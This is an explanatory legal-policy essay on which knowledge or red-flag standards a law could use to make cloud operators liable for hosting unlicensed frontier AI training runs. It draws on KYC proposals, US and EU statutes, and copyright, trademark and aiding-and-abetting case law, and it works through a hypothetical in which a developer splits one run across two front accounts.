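# Red-flag and willful-blindness standards for cloud operators hosting unlicensed AI training

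## Unlicensed AI training and the operator's state of mind

A cloud operator, which legal texts often call an "infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provider," rents out computing power from data centers it runs. Several proposals would require a license to train the most powerful AI models. If one of them became law and somebody trained such a model without a license on an operator's machines, a court or regulator would have to decide whether the operator was also liable. Much would depend on the operator's state of mind. A narrow rule would hold it liable only if it knew what its customer was doing. A broader rule would also cover an operator that deliberately avoided finding out, or that ignored red flags, which are circumstances that give reasonable grounds for suspicion and so trigger a duty to inquire.

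### Training on rented chips

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, a developer feeds it a batch of data, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so thousands of chips split the work and exchange results over fast links. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

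Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, cost about $500,000, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. At that rate, 15,000 of them cost about $470 million, not including a building or electricity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that running their own data centers is impractical for most developers. These developers instead rent from a small number of companies. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo (2024) in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.

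This makes the operator an attractive point of enforcement. The developer may be a shell company with three employees and no property, while the operator has a known address, valuable equipment and a business to protect, so fining it is worthwhile. The operator can also stop the run. Egan and Heim point out that it can restrict or shut off remote access at any stage, whereas exported chips cannot be recalled. The operator already records chip-hours for billing, and these can be converted into FLOP, the relevant measure.

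Some evidence from banking suggests that penalties on an intermediary change its conduct. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim, who recount this history, expect AI developers to try the same thing with computing power. The analogy is imperfect because a bank can read the amount of a deposit off the slip, while an operator cannot readily see what its customer is computing.

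Pressure on operators also has no effect on a developer that owns its chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the rules might eventually cover large in-house facilities too, but there the operator and the customer are the same company, so the question of what one knew about the other does not arise.

### Licenses and customer checks

A training license would be official permission that a developer must hold before starting a run above a stated size. Size is a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because the same result then takes less computation. However, people can estimate it before the run begins.

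No international training license exists. US export rules do restrict some training for particular foreign customers, but the restrictions depend on who the customer is and what the model is for, not on size alone. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The schemes that would require developers to seek permission to train, or require operators to question customers who train models, are all proposals, and some are no longer under consideration.

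Egan and Heim's scheme, which borrows from banking, would require know-your-customer checks for any customer approaching a threshold, set at first around the training size of models such as GPT-4. These checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The scheme does not itself create a license. The operator would collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and of the people who own or control it, and verify these against government registries. It would ask in general terms what the computing is for and, if the customer plans to sublet, to whom. It would then watch for purchases that outgrow the stated project, and for usage that looks like training when the customer had described running a finished model. It would report customers that fit a government's "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of their money is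 unclear. None of this involves reading the customer's code or data, and Egan and Heim concede that the operator therefore has trouble verifying what a customer says it will do.

The US government took up part of the idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, published a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require US operators to verify the identity of their foreign customers, collect their names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify the people who ultimately own each account. If an operator or one of its resellers became aware that a foreign customer was arranging to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, the operator would have to report the expected computing power,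 the start and completion dates, and details of the model and of the customer's security, as Allison and Triolo describe.

"Became aware" covers more than actual knowledge. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that knowledge in the draft also includes awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from willful blindness. The definition resembles the one in US export rules. BIS had not decided which warning signs should count, and it asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a covered model, according to the lawyers McClafferty and Mince (2024) in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

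The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the draft rule, calling know-your-customer duties costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It urged the government to revise or rescind the underlying executive order. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for the checks, so its complaint about cost is unsurprising. Its complaint about effectiveness is harder to dismiss, because an operator can verify a customer's name without learning what the customer is running. Comments closed in April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of that year. However, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

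California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Most of its duties fell on developers, but operators would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to establish who the customer was and why it wanted the computing power, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's work. Unlike the Commerce draft, the bill treated foreign and domestic customers alike.

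The later American bills contain less that applies to operators. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the obligations on developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and rules. After that, a company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill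 to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, contains no duty to identify or question customers. Operators could still be exposed, because the penalties apply to any person or entity that attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibitions. They include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, it also forbids possessing or funding a system with certain "precursor" traits, and its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Operators store their customers' models on their own disks, and it is unclear whether that amounts to possession. If it does, an operator that recklessly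 stored a forbidden system could face criminal penalties.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would leave little need to prove what an operator knew. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be physically present at the facility and check the training code. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would therefore see activity that an operator might otherwise claim not to have noticed. The parties would also assume that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. But the treaty would bind states, and each would still have to write a rule for the companies in its territory.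 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### One project, two customers

Suppose, then, a hypothetical law that requires a license for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that counts all the computation going into one model, whoever's name is on the account. Two newly formed companies each rent 15,000 H100 chips from the same operator for 98 days. Neither has a license. The size of a training run follows from a simple product:

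training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice; the remainder goes on waiting for data and for other chips. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training. With utilization at 40%, and 98 days coming to 98 × 86,400 = 8,467,200 seconds, each account performs

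15,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 8,467,200 ≈ 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Together the accounts perform about 1.005 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the licensing threshold. If the companies are unrelated and training separate models, each is at about half the threshold and within the law. If they are fronts for one developer who merges the two clusters' work into a single model, that developer has carried out unlicensed training. The invoices look the same in both cases, so the operator sees two customers under the threshold unless it connects the accounts.

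A further difficulty is that the operator bills for chip-hours, not for the computation performed, so each account shows 35,280,000 chip-hours whatever the utilization. At 39% utilization, the two accounts together would reach only 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody would need a license. Above roughly 80%, which is far higher than large training runs usually achieve, a single account would cross the licensing threshold alone. So even an operator that has linked the two customers may be unsure whether they have broken the law.

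The same developer would also have to split its work equally across 11 accounts to keep each one below the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Staying below the draft treaty's 10^24 ceiling would take 101 accounts, which would be much harder to pass off as a coincidence.

### Levels of fault

To know that it is hosting unlicensed training, the operator would have to know four facts: that the customers are training a model, that the two accounts serve one run, that the run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and that nobody holds a license for it. Its state of mind can differ from one fact to the next. For example, an order for 15,000 networked H100s may leave little doubt that the customer is training a model but reveal no connection to another company's account in the same building. The table covers the second fact, the connection between the accounts, and lists the levels of fault a law could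 require, from the most blameworthy to none.

| Level of fault | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Acting in order to bring about the forbidden result | The operator proposes two accounts so that the developer can avoid the license |
| Actual knowledge | Being aware that the fact in question is true | An engineer at one customer tells the account manager that both accounts serve one run |
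| Willful blindness | Believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation | The manager thinks the accounts probably belong together and tells staff not to compare the ownership records |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial risk that the fact is true | The manager sees a real chance of a link and carries on regardless |
| Reason to know | Having information from which a reasonable person would conclude that the fact is true, whatever one actually believed | The same person signed both contracts and the same bank account pays both bills, but nobody at the operator notices |
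| Negligence | Failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take | The operator never asks either company who owns it |
| Strict liability | Liability regardless of belief or care | The operator is liable even though it made every sensible check and the customers' forged papers fooled it |

Reason to know and negligence are very different standards for an operator, though lawyers often treat them as similar. Reason to know depends on information the operator already has. An operator that collects only a name and a payment method may have no reason to know that its two customers are the same entity. It may still be negligent if a reasonable operator renting out 15,000 chips would have asked.

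## Choosing between actual knowledge and ignored warning signs

Whoever drafts a rule for cloud operators has to decide separately how sure an operator must be before it is liable and what it must be sure of. A law could require certainty about something general, such as the fact that some customers train without licenses, or only suspicion about one particular training run. Two of the leading American cases on websites were decided on what the operator had to know about, although the degree of certainty may look like the more important choice.

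### The case for actual knowledge

An operator that knows its customer is training without a license also knows what to do about it, but a standard based on warning signs makes operators guess which signs a prosecutor will pick out once the outcome is known. This conflicts with fair notice, the legal principle that people should be able to tell in advance whether they are breaking the law. Fair notice matters most where penalties are severe. The Sanders and Casar bill would allow up to 20 years in prison, a harsh penalty for misreading an ambiguous purchase order. The objection applies to vague signs, and a regulator could mostly resolve it by publishing a list of specific ones, such as two customers paying from the same bank account.

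Customers also keep trade secrets on an operator's machines, including training code, data and half-finished models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models themselves, so some of their customers are also their competitors. Liability for missed warning signs would give these operators a reason, or an excuse, to look through a rival's work. But much of the useful evidence is in the contracts, invoices and chip counts that the operator already has, and comparing two invoices reveals nothing that the customers had not already handed over. Confidentiality is a good reason not to make operators read customers' code, but it hardly excuses them from checking these records.

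Legislatures have been unwilling to make online companies police their users. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which EduVerse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, rules out any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. American copyright law has a similar provision. Legislators wrote both for services that carry the speech of millions of people. Few customers can rent 15,000 linked chips for three months, so a duty to look closely at those few would be much narrower than general monitoring.

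Liability for missed warning signs would harm lawful customers in ways that are hard to measure. An operator facing that liability may turn away anyone who shows a sign, such as a three-week-old startup or a subsidiary whose foreign parent pays its bills. The rejected customer may never learn why. Operators have a reason to ask questions before refusing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, so the problem should be smaller than for banks, which can close a small account and lose almost nothing. Still, a startup that spends three months looking for chips elsewhere may not survive.

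The main weakness of an actual-knowledge rule is that it rewards operators for not looking. Return to the two accounts in the running example, and assume a price of $2 per chip-hour. Each account uses 35.28 million chip-hours, so together they bring in about $141 million. Call this revenue R. Let p be the operator's estimate of the chance that the accounts belong to one unlicensed project, and let c be the cost of a check that would reveal the truth. If the check confirms the suspicion, the operator has to cut off both customers and loses R. So under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge, the expected costs are

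looking: c + pR

not looking: 0

At p = 10%, looking costs the operator about $14 million on average, plus the cost of the check, and it gets nothing in return. At p = 50%, the average loss rises to about $71 million. The more suspicious the operator is, the more it gains by not looking, which is the opposite of what a licensing law needs to work. The calculation overstates the loss if the operator can quickly rent the chips to another customer. It also omits conscience, reputation, and the doctrine of willful blindness, which most legal systems would add in some form.

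The law professor Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that willful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge in US patent law. The doctrine would cover the suspicious manager who tells staff not to compare the two accounts, but not an operator whose sales staff never see the billing records and so never come to believe that anything is wrong. Adding willful blindness to an actual-knowledge rule therefore removes the incentive to avoid confirming a suspicion, but operators would still benefit from keeping staff away from information that might raise one.

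### The case for reaching ignored warnings

A wider rule would also make the operator liable if it ignored warning signs. One argument for this is that checking can cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that comparing the ownership records of two large accounts takes a compliance officer a few days and costs $5,000. If the check has a one in a thousand chance of stopping an unlicensed run, it is worth making whenever the run would do more than $5 million of harm. A legislature that required licenses would presumably think the harm could be far greater.

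The choice of standard also affects when an operator acts. When a website removes a pirated film, it stops further copying from that page, and the film's owner can claim money for the copies already made. But a trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it out of the building in under half an hour. After that, the operator can't get the model back by cutting off access to its chips. The run in the example lasts 98 days. An operator that must act on suspicion might start asking questions on day 10, while one that may wait until it is certain might not be certain until day 99, after the run has ended.

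A skeptic could answer that the harm is speculative, since the size of a run is only a rough guide to its danger and most models above any threshold may be harmless. That is a fair argument against having a license. But a legislature that requires permission for runs above 10^26 FLOP has already judged the risk to be worth some trouble, and it would be odd to reopen the question only for the operator's benefit. The argument is stronger for penalties, because a judge can sensibly consider how much harm, if any, a particular run did.

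It is less obvious that the wider rule would make operators look. Let F be the fine and d the chance that the authorities discover the violation and prove that the operator had ignored the signs. Not looking now costs the operator pdF, so looking is cheaper only if

pdF > c + pR, or equivalently dF > R + c/p

If the check costs almost nothing and d is one half, the fine has to exceed twice the revenue, or about $282 million. Below that, an operator that cared only about money would keep the customers and risk the fine. Widening the wording would therefore change little if the fine were small.

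Under a reason-to-know rule, an operator can also reduce its legal risk by collecting less information, for example by dropping the ownership question from its order form or accepting payment through a broker who conceals the payer. The rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to collect certain facts. Know-your-customer rules impose such a duty. A negligence rule does not need this added duty, but the operator has to predict what a court will think it should have asked.

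The wider rule also has drawbacks. Judges and juries looking back at a disaster tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were, and operators may protect themselves by reporting everything. Large companies can also afford compliance departments more easily than small ones, and a few large companies already dominate the market. This last concern is smaller if the duty applies only to very large orders, since an operator without a 15,000-chip cluster will not receive any.

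### Strict liability as the outer option

Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to establish what an account manager believed, and operators could not gain by staying ignorant. Operators would also have a reason to invent checks that regulators had not thought of, because any method that prevented a violation would save them money.

Sanctions law already takes this approach. The US Treasury's sanctions office can impose civil penalties on a company that did business with a sanctioned person without knowing it, and Britain has allowed civil penalties on the same basis for breaches of financial sanctions since June 2022. Both countries still require some degree of fault for a criminal conviction. Defenders of this distinction usually argue that a fine is just a business expense, whereas sending someone to prison passes judgment on them.

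The objection is that an operator can do everything right and still be held liable. The forged company papers in the running example would fool any reasonable person, and more care would not have helped. Under such a rule, an operator may decide it is safest to rent large clusters only to companies it has known for years. A federal appeals court had a similar worry in a dispute between the jeweler Tiffany and eBay. It refused to treat eBay itself as a trademark infringer merely because eBay could not guarantee that every "Tiffany" item on its site was genuine, since that would have discouraged the lawful resale of genuine ones.

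Strict liability also deters less where the potential harm is very large. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the possible damages exceed its assets, increasing them adds no deterrence. And an operator that discovers an unlicensed run after it has finished would incriminate itself by reporting it. The Treasury's sanctions office addresses this problem by halving the starting point for a penalty when a company comes forward. A legislature could go further and excuse any operator that proves it took reasonable precautions, as Britain does for companies whose agents pay bribes. The rule would then be close to negligence, except that the burden of proof would fall on the operator instead of the prosecutor. That may be the most valuable part of the arrangement when only the operator can document the facts.

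### Some customers, or this customer

Every large operator can probably guess that some customer will try to evade a licensing law. Whether this general awareness should count is a separate question from how certain the operator is. American courts faced this question in disputes over counterfeit jewelry and pirated videos, and in both they required more specific knowledge.

In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), Tiffany complained that sellers were using eBay to sell fakes. It had bought "Tiffany" items on the site in 2004 and 2005 and found that about three-quarters were counterfeit. The trial court thought Tiffany's method was flawed but accepted that a significant portion of the silver jewelry on offer was fake and that eBay knew there was a problem. The site carried about 100 million listings at any time, and eBay never handled the goods. eBay spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety,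 ran software that searched for suspicious listings, and removed any item Tiffany reported, usually within 12 hours.

The legal test came from Inwood v. Ives, an earlier Supreme Court case on mislabeled drugs, and was fairly broad. It covered a company that continues to supply "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Tiffany argued that eBay had reason to know, given all the evidence. The appeals court disagreed, reading the word "one" to mean that eBay had to know, or have reason to know, which particular listings were counterfeit. Tiffany's letters and surveys were strong evidence about the market as a whole, but they did not identify any sellers. When its complaints did identify sellers, eBay acted on them.

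Tiffany and its supporters objected that eBay would now have no incentive to look for fakes, and that brand owners would have to police the site day and night. The court replied that it could not rewrite the law, and that eBay had commercial reasons to act anyway because cheated buyers complained, as 125 did in the last six weeks of 2004. The commercial argument does not carry over to cloud computing. A developer that rents chips for an unlicensed run gets what it paid for, and if the model later harms somebody, the victim is unlikely to be the operator's customer. The licensing law would therefore have to give operators an incentive to look for unlicensed runs.

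Two years later, the same appeals court considered the meaning of "red flag" knowledge. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, shields companies that host users' material from liability if they meet certain conditions. A host loses this safe harbor if it has actual knowledge of infringing material, or is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent," and does not remove the material promptly. Courts call the second kind of awareness red-flag knowledge. The media company Viacom and others sued YouTube over some 79,000 clips and cited a survey in which YouTube employees estimated that 75% to 80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. Viacom argued that "facts or circumstances" must mean something less specific than actual knowledge, or the phrase would add nothing.

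In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), Judge Cabranes held that actual and red-flag knowledge both concern particular items, because a host can promptly remove something only if it knows what to remove. A host has actual knowledge if it believed a specific clip was infringing, which is a subjective test. It has red-flag knowledge if it was aware of facts that would have made the infringement of that specific clip obvious to a reasonable person, which is an objective test. He wrote that requiring only general awareness would create an "amorphous obligation" to take reasonable steps in response to a general problem.

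A drafter who borrows the phrase "red flag" may wrongly expect it to create a duty to inquire. The copyright statute expressly exempts hosts from having to look for infringement, so facts that merely call for an inquiry have little effect. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the same court held that it was not enough for an employee to have watched a video containing virtually all of a recognizable song, because the employee might not have known whether the user had permission. An engineer who notices an enormous training run is in much the same position, since the run looks identical with and without a license. If a training law adopted the copyright test word for word, an operator could see a great deal and still be protected from liability.

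Even so, the appeals court sent the case back because a jury could have found that YouTube knew about specific infringements. YouTube's founders had written emails about particular clips. In one, Steve Chen asked to leave beer commercials up for "another week or two." In another, about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, he reasoned that the worst outcome was a legal letter, after which YouTube would take the clip down. This is close to the calculation above, in which an operator weighs acting now against waiting. It was unclear whether those clips were among the ones in the lawsuit. The court also held that willful blindness still applied, despite the provision against monitoring.

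Willful blindness weakens the demand for specific knowledge. K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* describes a later case in which the watchmaker Omega sued the landlord of a building on Canal Street in New York where vendors sold counterfeits. The landlord argued that Omega needed to identify a specific vendor to whom the landlord had knowingly continued to rent. The court reaffirmed the willful-blindness standard and said that a defendant cannot rely on not knowing who the infringer is if it has deliberately avoided finding out. A cloud operator that strongly suspected one of its largest customers of unlicensed training, and had arranged not to learn which one, could expect a court to reject the same argument.

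European law makes a similar distinction. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, protects a hosting company that has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For claims for damages, the company must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. The same host could therefore be safe from prosecution and still have to compensate a victim. According to the act's preamble, a host does not acquire knowledge merely by being generally aware that people also use its service for illegal content. Under another article, a company does not lose its protection just because it investigates in good faith, which addresses the fear that whatever an operator finds will count against it.

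It is uncertain how far any of this covers training. The act treats cloud computing as hosting, but the exemption concerns information that a customer stores, and training is an activity rather than stored information. The European Court of Justice has also refused the exemption to providers whose active role gives them knowledge or control. An operator whose engineers spend weeks configuring a cluster for one customer might not qualify for this reason. Article 6 also leaves courts and authorities free to order a provider to end an infringement, regardless of what the provider knew.

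The judges had good reasons for requiring specific knowledge. If general awareness were enough, an operator that read a newspaper article about evasion would be liable for the next evader it happened to host, and could avoid this only by leaving the business. This reasoning holds for a duty to shut down runs, because an operator cannot shut down a run it cannot identify. But an operator can check whether any two of its largest customers share a payer without suspecting anyone in particular. It is therefore reasonable for general awareness to trigger a duty to have procedures, so long as the regulator spells them out, but not liability for a particular run.

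Knowing about "a particular run" could mean knowing every fact that makes it unlicensed, or only some of them. A drafter could require knowledge of the connection between the accounts but not of the run's size or the missing license. If the regulator keeps a register of licenses, the operator can look the customer up, so the drafter has little reason to accept "we assumed they had one" as an excuse.

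### When knowing is not enough

Under recent Supreme Court decisions, specific knowledge does not by itself make an operator liable if the law only forbids the developer to train without a license and does not address the operator's liability. We have so far assumed that such knowledge would be enough.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. The family argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. The statute covered anyone who aids and abets "by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The U.S. Supreme Court accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the companies knew that ISIS was using their services and that they were playing some role in its activities, but it ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding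 and abetting means consciously taking part in a wrong to help it succeed, and the companies had stood by while ISIS used services that were open to everybody. The family had not even alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the attack.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, noted that courts are wary of punishing a failure to act. The family identified no duty requiring such companies to cut off customers they discover using the service for illegal purposes. He observed that legislatures create such duties by statute when they want them. He added that even a duty to remove the content would not have made the companies' distant inaction aiding and abetting.

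A cloud operator's position is weaker than Twitter's in some respects. The unlicensed run takes place on its chips, so its connection to the run is direct, and customers seldom sign up anonymously for 15,000 chips. The Court also left open possible liability for suppliers of unusually dangerous goods and for routine services provided in an unusual way. It cited a 1943 case in which a registered distributor had mailed morphine far in excess of normal amounts and could be liable as a co-conspirator. Liability for this more direct kind of help might require less proof of a guilty mind. However, the comparison with morphine is imperfect. The quantity of morphine was itself suspicious because no honest doctor needed so much, while a licensed AI developer would need just as many chips as an unlicensed one.

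Cox v. Sony, decided on March 25, 2026, went further in the operator's favor. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices identifying connections used to share pirated music. Cox had a 13-strike policy for infringement. Over those two years, according to Ochoa, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, meaning for its part in its users' violations, because it had known about specific repeat infringers and kept serving them to keep the revenue.

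All nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, but they disagreed on the reasons. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough. Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged piracy, though only weakly, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

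Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability," as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reported. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting law, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from knowledge, for example when a company goes ahead despite being substantially certain that a particular wrong will follow. In her view, Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only a connection, which might be used by a family, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, or a smaller internet provider's thousands of customers.

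The two opinions would treat a cloud operator very differently. Under Sotomayor's approach, the operator in the example is easier to hold liable than Cox, because it has a contract with a named company and bills it for every chip. If it rented the chips through a reseller, its position would be closer to Cox's. Under Thomas's approach, the operator could know everything about the run and still escape liability, since rented chips have many lawful uses and it never encouraged anyone to evade the license. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Someone who sells a video recorder has no further dealings with the buyer, but a service provider has to decide every month whether to continue. The criticism seems right, and it applies even more strongly to an operator that can stop a run on any of its 98 days.

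Cox is a copyright decision, and its reach is unsettled. Ochoa expects litigants to use it against the "reason to know" standard that the Tiffany case relied on, because that standard is almost identical to the rule the Court disapproved in Cox. Cox did not change vicarious liability, which covers those who can control a wrongdoer and profit directly from the wrong, regardless of what they know. Two days after the ruling, X (formerly Twitter) told a federal court in Nashville that the music publishers' remaining claims against it now failed as a matter of law, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review. On April 6 the Supreme Court set aside a judgment similar to the one in Cox against another internet provider, Grande Communications.

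A licensing statute could avoid this problem. Thomas read copyright law narrowly because Congress usually says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's violation. A drafter who wants operators to be liable should therefore give them their own duty not to provide computing power for a training run once they have the specified level of knowledge or suspicion. The prosecutor would then have to show that the operator breached that duty, but not that it wanted the developer to succeed. Without such a clause, a court might never reach the question of whether the standard should be "knowledge" or "reason to know". If unlicensed training were a federal crime, the general law on aiding and abetting would still apply, but it requires intent to facilitate the crime.

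### Wider wording in Europe and Britain

Export controls and sanctions, by contrast, impose duties directly on the supplier, and several set a standard well below actual knowledge. None of the rules discussed here requires a license for AI training as such, but anyone drafting such a requirement could use their wording.

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) covers goods, software and technology that are not on the EU's control list but could contribute to certain dangerous uses, including weapons of mass destruction. An exporter needs a license if the authorities have informed it that an item is or may be intended for such a use. If the exporter is itself aware that the item is intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. Member states may choose to require a license even if the exporter only has grounds for suspecting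 that the item is or may be intended for such a use.

The small differences in wording matter because an exporter is "aware" only if the item *is* intended for the forbidden use, but can have grounds for suspecting that it *may be*. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on exporting surveillance technology, which interpret "aware" in the neighboring Article 5, say that it requires positive knowledge and that a mere possibility is not enough, but that an exporter cannot remain passive. An exporter that is aware of a problem has to tell the government and wait, which is much easier than deciding alone whether a customer is a criminal. Waiting would be awkward for cloud operators because a training run may already be under way, and a drafter would have to specify whether it could continue in the meantime.

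Britain kept the informed and aware triggers after leaving the EU, and it uses the suspicion trigger for weapons of mass destruction. Its Export Control Order 2008 requires a license if the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use, unless the exporter has made all reasonable inquiries and is satisfied that the suspicion is wrong. This answers the complaint about fair notice fairly well, because exporters don't have to be right about their customers as long as they ask and have good reason to believe the answers. The weakness is that "all reasonable inquiries" can mean very little or a great deal until somebody defines it.

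Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, which imposes EU sanctions on Russia, forbids anyone to take part "knowingly and intentionally" in getting around them. Since June 2024 this has expressly included anyone who does not seek that result but is aware that it may follow and accepts the possibility. The idea came from a 2011 judgment of the European Court of Justice on sanctions against Iran. This standard is wider than willful blindness because the person need only think a breach possible, not probable, and need not take any steps to avoid the truth. But it is still subjective, since someone must actually have thought a breach possible. Another article of the regulation protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it.

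It is hard to prove that someone "accepted" a possibility, and even harder to disprove it. A manager who thinks "this might be one project, but I doubt it" and signs the contract has arguably either accepted the risk or concluded that there was no problem. Some faint doubt is always possible on large orders, so a prosecutor could use this standard against almost anyone who had written the doubt down. Careful operators write things down more often than careless ones, so the rule may put them at greater risk of prosecution unless making an inquiry counts as proof that the operator did not accept the risk.

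### The options applied

To compare these standards, suppose the two companies in the running example are fronts for one developer. The account manager noticed that they had ordered identical clusters in the same week, thought a connection was possible but not likely, and did not ask. Both companies pay their invoices from the same bank account, but nobody at the operator has compared the payments. The manager has also read in the trade press that developers split training runs to avoid needing a license. The table assumes that the statute places a duty on the operator and that the only disputed point is the operator's state of mind about the link between the companies.

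| Option | What a prosecutor would have to show | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operator acted in order to help the developer avoid the license | Not liable |
| Actual knowledge only | The operator was aware that the accounts served one run | Not liable |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | Awareness, or a belief that the accounts probably served one run plus deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | Not liable: the manager thought a link possible, not probable |
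| Accepting a possible breach | The operator was aware that the accounts might serve one run and accepted this | Probably liable, if a court infers acceptance from the failure to ask |
| Recklessness | The operator consciously disregarded a substantial risk | Depends on how large the risk seemed to the manager |
| Reason to know | A reasonable person with the operator's information would have concluded that the accounts served one run | Uncertain: a shared bank account points to one owner, but one owner can train two models |
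| Grounds for suspecting, with a defense for reasonable inquiries | The operator's information gave grounds for suspicion | Liable, because it made no inquiries |
| Negligence | A reasonable operator would have checked | Liable if comparing the payers of very large accounts is ordinary care |
| Strict liability | The accounts served one run | Liable |
| General awareness | The operator knew that some developers split their runs | Liable, even without the identical orders or the shared bank account |

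Small differences in the facts would change some of these results. If the manager had thought a link probable but had been too busy to look into it, the operator would still escape liability under willful blindness, because being busy is not a deliberate step to avoid the truth. If the manager had emailed a colleague to say "let's not compare the bank details," that result would change. If the manager had asked both companies who owned them, received convincing forgeries and checked them against a government register, the operator would have a good defense under every standard in the table except strict liability and general awareness.

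## Defining knowledge: the export-control test and its inquiry procedure

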